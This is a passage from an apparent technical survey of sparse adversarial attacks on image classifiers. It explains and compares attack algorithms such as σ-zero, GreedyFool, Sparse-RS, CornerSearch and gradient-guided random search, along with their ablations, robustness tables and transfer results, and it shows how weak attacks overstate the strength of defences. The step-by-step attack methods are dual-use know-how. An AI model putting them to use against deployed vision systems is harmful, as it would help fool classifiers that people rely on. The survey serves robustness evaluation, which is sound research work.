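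Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient and divide it by its largest entry, so that the largest entry becomes 1 or −1.
2. Move δ against the gradient by a step size η, then clip the image to the valid range. The step size starts at 1 and gradually shrinks.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
4. Raise τ by 0.01η if the model now errs, and lower it by the same amount if it doesn't.

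The attack keeps the successful perturbation with the fewest changed values.

The next table shows what happens to three values in one iteration late in the attack, when η is 0.01 and τ is 0.05. The model already misclassifies the image, so only the smooth count affects the gradient.

| | Large change | Small change | No change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change at the start | 0.400 | 0.020 | 0 | |
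| True count | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Smooth count | 0.994 | 0.286 | 0 | 1.280 |
| Slope of the smooth count | 0.031 | 20.4 | 0 | |
| Change after the gradient step | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0 | |
| Change after thresholding | 0.400 | 0 | 0 | |
| True count afterwards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The smooth count barely affects the large change and pushes the small change towards zero, but only the threshold sets the small change to exactly zero. If the attack needed that change, the model will classify the image correctly again and the threshold will start to fall. The attack loss can then bring the change back.

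The threshold also determines which values change in the first step. If all the values in the four-value image are 0.5 and the gradient is (4, 3, 1, 0.5), dividing the gradient by its largest entry gives (1, 0.75, 0.25, 0.125). After the first step and clipping, the changes are (0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125), and the threshold of 0.3 removes the last two.

Cinà and colleagues removed parts of the attack to see how much each one matters. These are the median numbers of changed values, out of 3,072, for one CIFAR-10 model:

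| Version | Changed values |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 32 |
| Fixed threshold | 32 |
| No division by the largest gradient entry | 65 |
| Fixed threshold and no division | 505 |
| No threshold | 3,070 |
| No threshold and no division | 3,004 |

Without the threshold, the attack changed almost every value, like the generator with an ℓ1 penalty on its output. Adjusting the threshold made little difference on this model as long as the attack also rescaled the gradient. All six versions include the smooth count, so the test doesn't show how much it contributes. It may contribute little, since varying σ from 0.1 to 0.0000001 hardly changed the results in a separate test.

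The full σ-zero attack found smaller perturbations than the other attacks on every model in the main comparison. The table gives the median number of colour values changed by σ-zero and two other attacks, BBadv and FMN. BBadv starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. FMN is a fast attack designed for several norms.

| Model | σ-zero | BBadv | FMN | Time per image, σ-zero / BBadv |
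|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 11 | 16 | 26 | 0.7 s / 4.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 attacks | 32 | 34 | 52 | 0.4 s / 5.3 s |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 1.2 s / 232 s |
| ImageNet, transformer trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 23 | 31 | 58 | 5.7 s / 178 s |

BBadv comes close to σ-zero's counts but takes far longer, especially on ImageNet.

These medians are lower than they would be in most other papers, because they appear to include images that the model got wrong without any attack, counted as zero changes. The ordinary ResNet-18 misclassifies about 23% of clean images, so its median of 5 changed values is closer to the 35th percentile of the images that the attack had to alter.

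SparseFool's scores are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. In the tests by Cinà and colleagues, it fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 model on 57% of images, with a median of 3,072 changed values. Dong and colleagues had found a success rate of 100% and a median of 13 pixels, or at most 39 values. The models and implementations may differ, but such a large gap suggests that SparseFool was not working properly in the later comparison. Other researchers still need to confirm σ-zero's lead over well-tuned rivals.

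### Comparing minimum counts with a fixed budget

The minimum pixel counts for a set of images give an attack's success rate at any budget. Suppose an attack needs 2, 5, 9 and 30 pixels on four images and fails on a fifth. Its success rate is 40% at a budget of 5 pixels, 60% at 10 and 80% at 30. A single run per image is therefore enough to plot the success rate at every budget.

The curve is also fairer than an average count. If a second attack fails on the image that needs 30 pixels but matches the first attack on the others, its average over successful images is 5.3 pixels, compared with 11.5 for the first. The weaker attack looks better because it failed on a hard image. Cinà and colleagues avoid this by treating a failure as an infinite count and reporting the median.

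A minimum-count attack is at a disadvantage when attacks are compared at a single pixel budget k. If k is 10, reducing a perturbation from 8 pixels to 4 takes time but doesn't improve the attack's result. On another image, the attack may stop at 11 pixels, which counts as a failure, while a fixed-budget attack can use its whole run to search for 10 pixels that work.

GreedyFool did well despite this disadvantage. Dong and colleagues compared its success rates with those of PGD0, which they ran separately for each budget, using PGD0's default settings. Changed pixels could take any value in the full colour range.

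| Attack on ImageNet | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 200 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyFool | 42.7% | 67.2% | 82.9% | 94.6% |
| PGD0 | 38.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 92.6% |
| SparseFool | 25.0% | 38.1% | 56.0% | 75.2% |

SparseFool fooled the model on every image when it could change any number of pixels, but it did worse than PGD0 at all four pixel budgets. An attack's success rate without a limit is therefore a poor guide to its performance within a budget.

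GreedyFool's lead over PGD0 was larger in targeted attacks, with success rates of 85% and 64% when each could change 1,000 pixels. But PGD0 did better with a single pixel on CIFAR-10, succeeding on 15.2% of images compared with 12.4% for GreedyFool. This may be because GreedyFool adds a second pixel if its first choice fails, while PGD0 can keep trying other single pixels.

A minimum-count attack can also work to a fixed budget by stopping as soon as it finds a perturbation within that budget. Cinà and colleagues ran σ-zero this way when they compared it with fixed-budget attacks. A tester can also use a fixed-budget attack to look for the minimum count, by running it at different values of k and keeping the smallest that works. If each run halves the range of k left to search, about ten runs cover budgets of up to 1,024 pixels. The result may be too high, because an attack can fail by chance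 at one budget even though it would have succeeded at a smaller one.

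## How far can the gradient be trusted to choose pixels?

The gradient is useful for suggesting which pixels to change, but an attack should test each suggestion on the model before keeping it. The gradient predicts the effect of a small change, while an attack that limits the number of changed pixels may change each one a lot, even from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how accurate these predictions were on 17 classifiers and found that they were often poor. On two models trained to resist sparse attacks, the gradient ranked pixels worse than chance.

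### How large the error can be

The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so the model errs once the margin falls below zero. Multiplying a pixel's gradient by the change in its colour gives the predicted change in the margin. For colour values between 0 and 1, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* proves that changing one pixel satisfies

|actual change − predicted change| ≤ λC/2.

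Here C is the number of colour channels, and λ is the most the pixel's gradient can change per unit change in its colour. In this section, λ is not the sparsity coefficient.

The proof is based on how the gradient changes as the pixel moves from its old colour to its new one. After the colour has moved a distance s, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most λs. Over a move of length d, the resulting errors add up to at most λd²/2. Each of the C channels can move by at most 1, so d² is at most C.

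Suppose a grey pixel has a value of 0.2 and a gradient of −0.5. Turning it white raises its value by 0.8, which should lower the margin by 0.4. If λ is 1, the error is at most 0.32, so the margin must fall. If λ is 2, the error can reach 0.64, so the margin might rise by as much as 0.24.

The effects of smaller changes are much more predictable because the error bound depends on the square of the distance. Limiting a pixel's change to 8/255 shortens the longest possible move by a factor of about 32. The predicted effect shrinks by the same factor, but the error bound shrinks by a factor of about 1,000.

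We can be certain that a pixel ranked above another is better only if their predicted effects differ by more than the sum of their error bounds. How often this happens depends on λ, which the researchers did not estimate. They compared predictions with actual changes instead.

### Attacks that test their candidates

An attack can avoid these errors by making a change and running the model to see what happens. The one-pixel attack (OnePixel), which Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) introduced in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, does this with differential evolution, a method that gradually improves a population of candidates. Each candidate consists of a pixel's two coordinates and its three new colour values. The attack starts with 400 random candidates and repeats these steps up to 100 times:

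1. Create 400 new candidates, each by adding half the difference between two random candidates to a third. (The printed formula has a plus sign where the usual one has a minus, probably by mistake.)
2. Run the model on the image with each new candidate applied.
3. Compare each new candidate with one old candidate and keep the better of the two.

A full search runs the model about 40,000 times. Changing one pixel fooled three CIFAR-10 networks on 23% to 35% of images, and AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, on 16%. Su and colleagues also report rates of 64% to 73% on another version of the CIFAR-10 test set, but some of its images are already blurred, rotated or damaged.

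CornerSearch, by Croce and Hein, tests single pixels more systematically. It tries eight "corner" colours at every pixel, with each channel set to either 0 or 1. This takes 8,192 runs of the model for a 32×32 image and 401,408 for a 224×224 image. It then ranks the changes by their measured effect and combines changes from the top 100 at random, starting with two at a time and adding more until the model misclassifies the image. Higher-ranked changes are more likely to be chosen, and the first is 199 times as likely as the hundredth.

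On one CIFAR-10 network, CornerSearch changed a median of 2 pixels, compared with 12 for SparseFool and 47 for JSMA. On a simplified version of ImageNet with nine classes, it changed a median of 50 pixels and SparseFool changed 101. But CornerSearch took about 55 times as long and failed on 7% of the images, whereas SparseFool always succeeded. CornerSearch also ranks changes by testing each one on the original image, so its ranking can't show which changes work well together.

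Sparse-RS tests whole sets of pixels instead. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, use this procedure:

1. Choose k random pixels and give each one a random corner colour.
2. Swap some of them for other random pixels, also with random corner colours.
3. Run the model on the new image, and keep the new set only if the loss improves.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, swapping fewer pixels as the search goes on.

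The attack needs the model's scores but not its gradient, and every candidate stays within the pixel budget. With a budget of 150 pixels, it fooled a VGG network on every ImageNet image tested, and half of the images needed 25 queries or fewer.

Sparse-RS also beat attacks that use the gradient. With 50 pixels and 10,000 queries, it raised the VGG network's error rate to 98%, compared with 87% for PGD0. CornerSearch reached 82% with 600,000 queries.

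Song, Go and colleagues (2026) show in *SegPAR* that testing candidates can work even when a model that labels every pixel of an image returns only those labels.

### Why it matters to keep only improvements

Sparse-RS chooses pixels at random, yet it makes steady progress because it never accepts a worse set. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calculates how much this matters in an example where the attack can change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels. Changing any of 50 helpful pixels lowers the margin by the same amount, changing the others has no effect, and the model misclassifies the image once the attack has changed 10 helpful pixels.

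An attack that keeps only improvements swaps one random pixel at a time. A swap helps if it removes an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one:

| Helpful pixels so far | Chance that a swap helps | Average steps to the next helpful pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 20.1 |
| 3 | 4.0% | 25.1 |
| 6 | 3.1% | 32.6 |
| 9 | 2.2% | 44.5 |

Finding all ten takes about 300 steps on average. If the attack accepts every step and its gradient carries no information about which pixels are helpful, each new set is no better than a random one. A random set contains about one helpful pixel on average. The chance that it contains ten is at most 1.4 in 100 million, so the attack succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps.

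Real gradient attacks do much better than this because their gradients usually carry some information. The assumption that effects add up is more realistic. Removing one pixel and adding another had an effect on the margin that closely matched the sum of the two separate effects, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. However, this tested one swap at a time, not ten pixels together.

### What the gradient predicts well

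To measure how reliable the gradient was, the researchers ran a search on each model and paused it before steps 100 and 1,000. At each pause, they tried adding every unselected pixel and removing every selected one, then compared the real effects with the gradient's predictions.

The table gives results from the second pause. In the middle columns, 1 means the gradient ranked the pixels in the right order, 0 means its ranking was useless, and a negative number means it tended to reverse the order. The last column shows how often the gradient picked the best of the eight corner colours for a new pixel, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance. sAT and sTRADES are models that Zhong and Liu trained on images attacked by Sparse-PGD.

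| Model | Ranking of pixels to add | Ranking of pixels to remove | Best colour picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.00 | 0.14 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 0.28 | 0.17 | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks | 0.21 | 0.40 | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | −0.24 | −0.15 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | −0.17 | −0.14 | 11% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | −0.17 | 0.43 | 21% |
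| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 0.06 | 0.65 | 15% |
| ImageNet, transformer trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 0.12 | 0.63 | 23% |

On all five ImageNet models, the gradient was much better at ranking pixels to remove than pixels to add. On CIFAR-10, the removal ranking was better on all four models trained against ℓ2 attacks, but worse on the four convolutional networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

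The pixels that the gradient ranks highest can be the worst ones to add. On an ImageNet ResNet-18 trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the gradient predicted that adding one of the top 0.1% of unselected pixels (about 50 per image) would lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but the margin rose by 0.020. An attack that always takes the top-ranked pixel would often raise the margin instead of lowering it.

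The gradient is more useful for choosing a new pixel's colour than its location. For each channel, the gradient's sign shows whether to move the value to 0 or to 1. This takes only three signs at one pixel, whereas choosing a location means comparing thousands of pixels, each with its own prediction error. In a test that added pixels at random locations, colours chosen by sign led to an improvement 1.3 to 3.0 times as often as random corner colours on the nine CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks. On ImageNet the ratio was only 1.06 to 1.22, and on sAT and sTRADES the random colours did better.

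### Letting the loss decide

The researchers combined these findings in Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). Like Sparse-RS, it starts with k random pixels and keeps a new set only if the margin falls, but it uses the gradient to choose the swaps:

1. Score every unselected pixel by its predicted benefit, and every selected pixel by how much it currently contributes.
2. Draw the pixels to add at random, with a mild preference for high scores.
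3. Draw the same number of pixels to remove, with a stronger preference for those that contribute least.
4. Set each new pixel to the corner colour given by the signs of its gradient.
5. Run the model on the new image, and keep the new set only if the margin falls.

After a failed swap, GRS doesn't try the same pixels again until it finds an improvement or runs out of untried pixels. Without this rule, it would keep drawing the same few high-scoring pixels, because the gradient stays the same until the set changes.

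A temperature T controls how strongly GRS follows each ranking. The chance of drawing a pixel is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the pixel's score in standard deviations above the average. GRS uses T = 4 for additions and T = 1 for removals.

| Score above average | Relative chance at T = 4 | Relative chance at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 standard deviations | 12 | about 22,000 |

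Scores on ImageNet include extreme values, so a low temperature would restrict the search to a few pixels. In a trial on two ImageNet models, lowering the temperature for additions from 4 to 1 weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy from 7.4% to 13.0% on one model and from 7.8% to 11.0% on the other.

The next table shows how much the two main components matter on CIFAR-10, measured by robust accuracy after 10,000 steps. The version without the gradient chooses both pixels and colours at random.

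| Model | Pixel budget | GRS | GRS accepting every candidate | No gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 6.0% | 17.5% | 7.1% |
| Trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 20 | 4.6% | 26.1% | 7.5% |
| Trained against ℓ2 attacks | 20 | 6.4% | 24.4% | 12.2% |
| sTRADES | 20 | 58.0% | 87.2% | 61.8% |

Rejecting bad candidates matters far more than using the gradient. The comparison also favours the gradient, because a GRS step takes about three times as much computation as a step without the gradient. With the same computation, random search could take more steps and might partly or fully catch up.

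For sTRADES, the gradient's rankings and choice of colours were both worse than chance, yet GRS still did better with the gradient than without it. The researchers do not explain why.

### One search against three attacks

Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS each do well on models where the other does badly. Zhong and Liu therefore combine them in sparse-AutoAttack, a standard test for pixel-limited attacks. It runs the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 iterations each. Each attack runs only on images where the earlier ones failed, and an image counts as robust only if all three fail.

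The table compares robust accuracy under these attacks and GRS.

| Model | Pixel budget | Better Sparse-PGD run | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
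| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, transformer trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 100 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The main comparison covered 18 combinations of model and budget. GRS was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack on eight and significantly weaker on one, with no significant difference on the other nine. GRS also needs less computation. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, 10,000 steps of GRS take the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, while sparse-AutoAttack can take up to 70,000. Sparse-AutoAttack needs fewer on images that one of its first attacks breaks.

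In the main comparison, GRS lost only on the ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 model in the table. Running an earlier version of GRS for 23,000 steps lowered that model's robust accuracy to 5.6%, still above the ensemble's 4.7%. GRS also lost on the ordinary ResNet-50 with 100 pixels, and in one of three runs with 50 pixels. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks, GRS with a budget of 20 pixels left 20.3% of images correctly classified, compared with 19.8% for Sparse-RS alone, but this small gap could be due to chance.

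The researchers acknowledge other limitations. The error bounds cover one step at a time and assume that the gradient changes smoothly, which is only partly true of ReLU networks. The bounds can therefore help explain the measurements but can't predict how well an attack will do. The researchers also chose three of GRS's settings by comparing nine variants on two ImageNet models, using separate images. These settings also helped on the other three ImageNet models, though the gain on one was small enough to be due to chance. GRS also needs the model's gradient, so it can't replace Sparse-RS when an attacker can only query the model.

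Even the stronger attack on a given model misses some images that the weaker one fools it on. On the ImageNet transformer, 26.4% of images survived GRS and 28.4% survived sparse-AutoAttack, but only 23.4% survived both. Each figure is an upper limit on the model's true robustness.

### When a defence looks stronger than it is

sAT and sTRADES are two forms of sparse adversarial training. Both attack each batch of training images with a short run of Sparse-PGD, choosing the projected or unprojected version at random. sAT then trains the model to classify the attacked images correctly. sTRADES trains it to classify the clean images correctly and adds a penalty if its output changes under attack. A follow-up, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), combines this penalty with softened labels to make such training faster.

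On clean CIFAR-10 images, Zhong and Liu measured an accuracy of 84.5% for sAT and 89.8% for sTRADES, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary model. When an attack can change 20 pixels, their robust accuracies are 75.0% and 80.5% under Sparse-PGD, but only 34.8% and 58.0% under GRS. Testing with Sparse-PGD alone would therefore overstate the robustness of both defences, and that of sAT by more than a factor of two. Both still help a great deal, since the ℓ∞-trained model in the comparison kept only 4.6%.

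The training itself may have caused this. Training can improve a model's results against Sparse-PGD by making the model harder to fool or by making its gradient misleading, which is called gradient masking. Zhong and Liu find gradient masking in many sparse attacks and attribute it to the pixel budget, because enforcing the budget often moves an update away from the gradient's direction. The reversed rankings on sAT and sTRADES suggest that the gradient itself is also misleading for these models.

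Testing several pixel budgets can reveal the problem. When the budget for attacking sAT rose from 5 pixels to 30, robust accuracy fell only from 80% to 72% under the better Sparse-PGD run, but from 73% to 20% under Sparse-RS. An attack that barely improves with six times as many pixels is probably failing to find good ones.

The gaps between attacks are even larger on other defences. In the next table, the first row comes from tests by Croce and Hein, and the other two from Zhong and Liu.

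| Model | Pixel budget | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 15 | PGD0: 60.0% | CornerSearch: 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on PGD0 with the TRADES penalty | 20 | PGD0: 61.1% | Sparse-RS: 4.9% |
| Traffic signs, trained on PGD0 | 600 | Sparse-RS: 37.6% | Sparse-PGD: 0.0% |

In the first two rows, testing with only one gradient attack would have put a model's robust accuracy at about 60% when it was almost zero. The second model had been trained on the same attack that produced this overestimate. On the traffic-sign model, random search was the weaker attack. It found too few of the useful pixels among each image's 50,176 within 10,000 queries, while Sparse-PGD broke every image. A defence therefore needs testing with both kinds of attack, or with one that uses the gradient to propose changes and the model's actual output to decide which to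 keep.

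## What does control over each image cost in speed and transfer?

Direct attacks fool the source model more reliably than sparse generators do, but they usually take at least hundreds of times as long per image, and their perturbations tend to transfer less well. Controlling the pixel count doesn't explain the whole difference. The direct attacks in the published comparisons lack techniques that are common in dense attacks and improve transfer. The times reported for generators also exclude training, and no published figure shows how long training takes.

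### Seconds against milliseconds

He and colleagues found that TSAA took 6 milliseconds per image. With ResNet-50 as the source model and a bound of 10 levels, GreedyFool took 20.49 seconds, about 3,400 times as long, to reach a similar transfer rate on Inception-v3 (12%, compared with 9% for TSAA). In all their runs at similar densities, direct attacks took roughly 970 to 14,000 times as long as TSAA.

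GreedyFool spent much of that time changing more pixels than it needed to fool the source model, because He and colleagues made it continue past the first error to bring the share of changed pixels close to TSAA's. At its default settings, it changed 0.59% of the pixels instead of 12.64% and took 1.22 seconds.

Ming and colleagues found similar times for attacks on Inception-v3: 74 seconds for GreedyFool, 55 for PGD0, 15 for SparseFool and 0.0057 for TSAA. Their own generator, EGS-TSSA, took 0.0096 seconds, longer than TSAA, probably because it also computes an activation map from the source model for each image.

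A direct gradient attack runs a forward and a backward pass through the source model at every step, so its running time depends mainly on the number of steps. Zhong and Liu timed attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, in batches of 500, against their robust model sTRADES. The projected version of Sparse-PGD took 42 minutes (2.5 seconds per image), Sparse-RS took 59 minutes, and PGD0 took 750 minutes. Sparse-PGD failed on most images and ran for close to its full 10,000 iterations on those, so each iteration took about 0.25 milliseconds per image. At that rate, the 20-iteration runs used in adversarial training would take about 5 milliseconds per image. TSAA is no faster than these short runs, although it processes much larger images.

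### How many images repay the training?

He and colleagues trained TSAA on the whole ImageNet training set, which has about 1.28 million images. Song and Jung trained each of their generators for 15 passes through it. Neither they nor Ming and colleagues report how many hours this took, so we can't calculate the break-even point from their papers. The formula is

N = T / (t_direct − t_generator),

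where N is the number of images at which both approaches have taken the same total time, T is the training time, and the other two terms are the times per image. With 20.49 seconds for GreedyFool and 0.006 for TSAA, each hour of training takes as long as attacking 176 images directly. With GreedyFool's default time of 1.22 seconds, the figure is about 2,970 images.

T is roughly 32 hours if training makes fifteen passes through the training set, or about 19 million images, at 6 milliseconds each. The slower version of GreedyFool could attack 5,600 images in that time. Training in batches would reduce T, but running the source model and computing gradients would increase it. If training took ten times as long, the break-even point would be about 56,000 images, slightly more than the ImageNet validation set.

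The slower GreedyFool needs about 28 hours for a test on 5,000 images, like the one by He and colleagues. A generator that takes longer than that to train saves no time on such a test. T should also include any runs needed to find a suitable sparsity coefficient. A new source model, magnitude bound or target class usually requires another generator.

### Success on the source and on unseen models

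He and colleagues compared TSAA with direct attacks on Inception-v3, allowing changes of up to 255 levels. "Extended" marks attacks they adjusted to change more pixels than the default. The last four columns give the percentage of images that fooled each model.

| Attack | Density | Seconds per image | Inception-v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 0.56% | 62.2 | 56.5 | 22.0 | 23.6 | 9.7 |
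| SparseFool | 0.26% | 13.8 | 99.9 | 7.3 | 14.2 | 5.0 |
| SparseFool, extended | 0.52% | 8.8 | 100.0 | 11.8 | 24.5 | 7.0 |
| GreedyFool | 0.11% | 7.1 | 100.0 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| GreedyFool, extended | 0.67% | 63.1 | 100.0 | 15.1 | 26.4 | 11.9 |
| TSAA | 0.46% | 0.006 | 61.2 | 63.8 | 85.9 | 46.2 |

TSAA transfers far better than any of the direct attacks here, even though the extended GreedyFool changes more pixels. But on the source model, TSAA fails on almost 40% of images, while GreedyFool never fails.

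PGD0 may do worse here than it should. With a budget of 0.56%, or about 500 pixels, it fooled the source model on only 56.5% of images. Dong and colleagues reported 92.6% for PGD0 on ImageNet with 200 pixels.

The two GreedyFool rows also show that stopping as soon as the source model misclassifies the image reduces transfer. The extended version continues until the wrong class leads by 15 points in the source model's scores. This raised the transfer rate on ResNet-50 from 2% to 15% but multiplied the number of changed pixels by six.

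### Does optimising one image overfit the source model?

He et al. attribute the poor transfer of direct attacks to overfitting. A direct attack follows one model's gradient on one image, so it can exploit quirks that other models don't share. A generator has to find changes that work on many images, which should favour more general weaknesses.

Their test with a separate generator for each image supports this. Success on Inception-v3 rose from 61.24% with TSAA to 87.07%, but the transfer rate on ResNet-50 fell from 63.76% to 43.97%.

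But overfitting to single images explains only part of the gap between TSAA and the direct attacks, because the single-image generator still transferred much better than GreedyFool:

| Attack | Density | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyFool, extended | 0.67% | 15.1% | 26.4% | 11.9% |
| Separate generator for each image | 0.47% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 23.3% |
| TSAA, trained on many images | 0.46% | 63.8% | 85.9% | 46.2% |
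| Share of the gap closed without other images | | 59% | 66% | 33% |

On ResNet-50 and VGG-16, TSAA keeps most of its advantage over GreedyFool when its generator is trained on only one image. Something other than training on many images must therefore help, such as the generator's loss or its convolutional layers. Because these layers apply the same filters everywhere, they may produce more regular patterns than separately chosen pixels. Ming and colleagues suggest that highly transferable perturbations made on convolutional networks are continuous and strongly structured. A direct attack that favours such structure might therefore transfer better without any training, but the test by He and colleagues doesn't isolate this effect.

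### Where the generator loses

TSAA did worse than some direct attacks when He and colleagues made perturbations on ResNet-50 and tested them on Inception-v3. With changes of up to 255 levels, TSAA succeeded on 25.9% of images, against 27.2% for the extended SparseFool and 29.1% for the extended GreedyFool, which both changed slightly more pixels. With changes of up to 10 levels, TSAA succeeded on 9.2%, less than all three direct attacks at similar densities. PGD0 reached 11.4% and SparseFool 11.9% while changing fewer pixels than TSAA.

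He and colleagues suggest that image size may be responsible, since ResNet-50 takes 224×224 images and Inception-v3 takes 299×299. That can't be the whole explanation, because EGS-TSSA was also trained on 224×224 images and reached 41.6% and 14.8% in the same two settings, more than any of the direct attacks.

Targeted attacks barely transferred. The next table shows how often each model predicted the chosen class, again with Inception-v3 as the source and changes of up to 255 levels.

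| Target class | Attack | Inception-v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulture | PGD0 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Vulture | GreedyFool | 100.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| Vulture | TSAA | 34.28% | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.40% |
| Bubble | PGD0 | 0.00% | 2.25% | 6.50% | 0.38% |
| Bubble | GreedyFool | 99.90% | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.06% |
| Bubble | TSAA | 35.38% | 10.38% | 9.08% | 3.66% |

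Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would produce "vulture" 0.1% of the time, and TSAA's best rate for that class was 0.4%. TSAA did better with "bubble", but some of that success may not come from the attack, because some models may tend to classify speckled images as "bubble" anyway. PGD0 never made the source model predict "bubble", yet VGG-16 predicted it for 6.5% of PGD0's images.

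EGS-TSSA transferred much better for "bubble", with rates of 25% to 54% on the three unseen models. But when ResNet-50 was the source, Inception-v3 classified only 2.2% of images as "bubble". Ming and colleagues didn't test "vulture", so we don't know whether limiting the changes to important regions also helps with the harder class.

### The 2026 comparison at about 10% density

Song and Jung compared five direct attacks with the three sparse generators, with and without density feedback. They used ResNet-50 as the source model and a bound of 10 levels. The last two columns show average success rates on unseen models.

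| Attack | Density | ResNet-50 (source) | Five convolutional networks | Five transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 12.90% | 100.00% | 13.67% | 4.58% |
| sPGD, projected | 9.99% | 99.95% | 14.46% | 5.65% |
| GreedyFool | 12.72% | 100.00% | 15.60% | 5.91% |
| PGD0 | 10.00% | 100.00% | 18.78% | 6.85% |
| sPGD, unprojected | 9.99% | 99.95% | 20.27% | 6.93% |
| TSAA | 10.86% | 75.41% | 25.23% | 7.48% |
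| EGS-TSSA | 10.22% | 76.81% | 29.24% | 8.87% |
| GPG | 11.69% | 80.67% | 32.99% | 9.08% |
| EGS-TSSA with feedback | 10.89% | 87.54% | 29.54% | 8.47% |
| TSAA with feedback | 9.99% | 84.63% | 40.83% | 12.65% |
| GPG with feedback | 10.82% | 83.12% | 42.09% | 13.45% |

Without feedback, TSAA leads the best direct attack by only five points on convolutional networks and about half a point on transformers. Feedback increases its lead on convolutional networks to more than 20 points, at the same density as sPGD. But no attack reaches an average of 14% on the transformers, and even with feedback, GPG and TSAA both do very slightly worse than unprojected sPGD on one of them, Swin-T.

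Density differences of up to three points don't explain the generators' lead on convolutional networks, since SparseFool and GreedyFool changed the most pixels and transferred poorly. The test sets also differed in size, with 5,000 images for the direct attacks and 50,000 for the generators, but a sample of 5,000 gives each rate a margin of error of only about one point. The half-point gap on transformers is smaller than that margin, so it could be due to chance.

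The choice of target models matters much more, because the gain from feedback mostly doesn't extend to networks less similar to the source model. Feedback raised TSAA's rate from 29% to 59% on DenseNet-161 and from 32% to 75% on Wide ResNet-50, which is closely related to the source model. On the other three convolutional networks (Inception-v3, VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B6), which are less similar, the average rose only from 21.7% to 23.2% for TSAA and fell slightly for GPG, from 24.8% to 24.6%. Both generators still beat unprojected sPGD, which averaged 14.1% on those three.

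Results for generators also vary more between studies. Two studies, one by He and colleagues and one by Song and Jung, tested PGD0 from ResNet-50 at about 10% density, and their transfer rates on Inception-v3, VGG-16 and DenseNet-161 differ by at most three points. Their rates for TSAA also agree on VGG-16, but differ by 22 points on DenseNet-161. A generator's result depends on the training run, and neither study reports how much the transfer rate varies between repeated runs.

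### Direct attacks designed for transfer

The direct attacks in these comparisons have no component meant to improve transfer, but research on dense attacks offers several. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes methods that smooth the optimisation, such as momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) lists input transformations, such as resizing the image or shuffling and rotating blocks of it. An attack using these transformations combines gradients from several altered copies of the image, so the perturbation depends less on one exact input.

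*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) explains that input transformations act like data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its data so that it doesn't memorise the originals. These transformations could therefore reduce overfitting without a trained generator.

An attacker can also use several source models at once. This could be especially useful with a pixel budget, because it affects which pixels the attack chooses. In this example, the numbers show how much changing each pixel would raise the loss of two source models:

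| Pixel | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |

An attack limited to one pixel would choose A if it used only model 1, C if it used only model 2, and B if it used the average. B is more likely to affect a third model because it affects both of the first two.

The extra gradients make the attack slower. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) notes that using several models takes computing power and time, which limits their practical use. A 500-step attack with five source models and four altered copies of the image needs 10,000 gradient calculations instead of 500.

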